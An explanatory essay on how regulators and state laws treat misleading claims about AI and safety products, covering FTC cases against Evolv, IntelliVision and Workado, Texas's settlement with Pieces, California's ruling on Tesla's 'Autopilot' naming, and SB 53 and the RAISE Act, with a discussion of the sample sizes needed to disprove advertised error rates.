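In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceptive claims, including claims it had no adequate evidence for. In November 2024, the FTC took action against Evolv Technologies, whose walk-through scanners screen people for weapons in schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items.

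In October 2022, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv had advertised the scanner as if it produced no misses or false alarms, although it was a statistical check with the usual tradeoff between the two.

Evolv had also promoted a test by a "fully independent third party". The complaint alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). A developer that publishes test results should therefore disclose its part in the testing.

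Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, which the FTC filed with its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids Evolv from making claims about weapon detection, false alarms or test results without "competent and reliable evidence". This means evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order also applies to claims that a product's name implies.

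Evolv didn't have to pay anything, although some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. Ferguson explains that a Supreme Court ruling prevents the FTC from using this type of lawsuit to recover money for past deception. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but not the schools' right to cancel.

A week later, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision for allegedly advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, according to Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*. Like "all", "free of" is absolute, so no test on a sample of faces could prove the claim.

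### Workado and Pieces: disputed rates

A company can also face legal action over an accuracy figure. Workado advertised that its detector could distinguish AI-generated text from human writing with over 98% accuracy, across all types of text. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the underlying model had been tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, the detector was right about 53% of the time.

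Workado's detector may have done much better on student essays. A figure from one kind of case is weak evidence about another, as with the miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode. The proposed order required Workado to have evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to post a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim. The FTC later approved the final order 3–0.

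In September 2024, Texas settled a dispute with Pieces Technologies over an advertised error rate. The company sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which the state called "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

By the 3/n rule, supporting a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent cases without a severe error. Medically qualified people would have to check each case against the patient's record, or the company would have to show that a cheaper method was reliable. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe" and whether a "case" is a sentence, a note or a patient.

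The settlement addressed the second problem by requiring Pieces to explain its metrics in its advertising or have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately and denied any wrongdoing. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the rate was false, and the public still doesn't know the true rate.

### Tesla's product names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features needed a driver's constant supervision.

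In its defence, Tesla pointed to numerous disclosures that drivers had to supervise the car, and argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years.

An administrative law judge rejected these defences in November 2025, so correct details elsewhere did not make up for a misleading name. The Daily Dot reports the judge's reasoning that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without the driver's constant attention. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which described the names as part of an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using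 ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before any suspension of the dealer licence (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

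Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, disputing whether the DMV proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Few people will pay for their own lawsuit over a misleading product name, so enforcement depends heavily on regulators.

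### What a regulator would have to prove

None of these cases concerned an AI agent or its guardrails, but the same principles would apply to the payment assistant. If its developer advertised that the $500 cap "always" holds, a bank record showing that the assistant sent $501 to one account in a day would disprove the claim. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for such a payment, because an engineer could read the code and find that payments go through whenever the counter crashes, or that a language model decides whether two recipients are the same.

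A developer can reply that one of the cap's assumptions failed, for example because two administrators conspired, but only if it published those assumptions instead of just writing "always". The regulator would then have to show that the developer had no good reason to rely on that assumption, or that customers were unlikely to see it stated.

How hard it is to disprove a rate depends on how wrong it is and how rare the failures are:

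| Advertised rate | Suppose the true rate is | Cases the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of texts classified correctly | 53% | About 20 |
| 4% of private emails missed | 6% | About 680 |
| 1 severe error in 100,000 notes | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

(The last two figures give the regulator an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest seller. Courts don't necessarily require that standard.)

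When failures are rare, asking the seller for its evidence is much easier than measuring the true failure rate. If a company advertises 1 error in 100,000 notes but has checked only 2,000, the FTC can challenge the claim as unsubstantiated without measuring the rate itself. The evidence also has to suit the claim. A year without an overpayment is poor support for a claim that a system "always" prevents them. A code review or proof of the payment check, together with evidence that every payment goes through it, would be much better.

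Accurate but misleading figures are harder to challenge than false ones. A developer might advertise that "99% of attacks fail" when its testers tried each attack only once. The figure could be correct, so the regulator would have to show that customers thought it also covered attackers who keep trying. Surveys can provide this evidence. For example, one survey asked drivers what they could safely do with "Autopilot" on.

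### Frontier developers in California and New York

Two state laws specifically address claims about catastrophic risk. One is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies to developers of "frontier" models, those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

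The ban exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that has never tested its filter, but sincerely believes it blocks every request for help with a biological weapon, may meet the first condition but not the second.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A false claim about the assistant's spending cap would normally fall outside SB 53, but ordinary consumer law would still apply.

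SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to report miss rates or sample sizes, or to distinguish enforced safeguards from statistical ones. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but they generally have to describe and justify what they removed.

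Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness for claims like "we follow our safety framework", which outsiders can rarely check. The law does protect employees who report violations, and they may be the only people who know that a statement is false.

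New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* repeats California's ban on misleading statements, and its exception, almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the penalties in the two laws. The main differences that affect safety claims are:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
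| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Filing with the state | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years |

The disclosure statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not how well its safeguards work. Faster incident reports may be more useful for checking claims, since they could show officials that a safeguard failed soon after a developer called it reliable. But the public can't request these reports under New York's freedom of information law.

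The RAISE Act gives the public no new right to sue, and its fines for misleading statements apply only to large developers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

### Does liability discourage publishing error rates?

A company that publishes a miss rate for its AI assistant's privacy safeguard, such as 4%, gives regulators and rivals something to test. If the assistant then leaks a patient's diagnosis, the patient's lawyer can cite that rate as proof that the company knew leaks would happen. A promise of "advanced privacy protection" is much harder to disprove. A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argues that frontier developers may find it safer not to discuss catastrophic risk at all.

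In the cases above, though, regulators objected to companies making allegedly too favourable claims, not to companies admitting an error rate. A developer who publishes the 4% and the test behind it is less exposed to a charge of deception than one who promises that private data never leaks. SB 53 also protects reasonable statements that later prove wrong. Vague wording isn't always safe, since Tesla lost its case partly because of ambiguity.

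Publishing a safeguard's miss rate addresses concerns about deception better than concerns about negligence, because the published rate can still help a customer prove that the developer knew of a danger. Keeping the rate secret may not help, since a court can order the developer to hand over its internal tests. But a developer can avoid having any tests to hand over by never measuring the rate, which is the worst outcome for users.

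A duty to test and disclose removes that option. The EU will impose one on high-risk systems from December 2027, but it probably won't cover the payment assistant. Lawmakers could cover such products with a narrower rule that requires any company advertising a safeguard to publish its error rates. Under the same rule, an honest result from a recognised test couldn't by itself count as evidence of negligence. The rule would first require agreement on which tests to recognise. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for reliable evidence of AI performance are still being developed.
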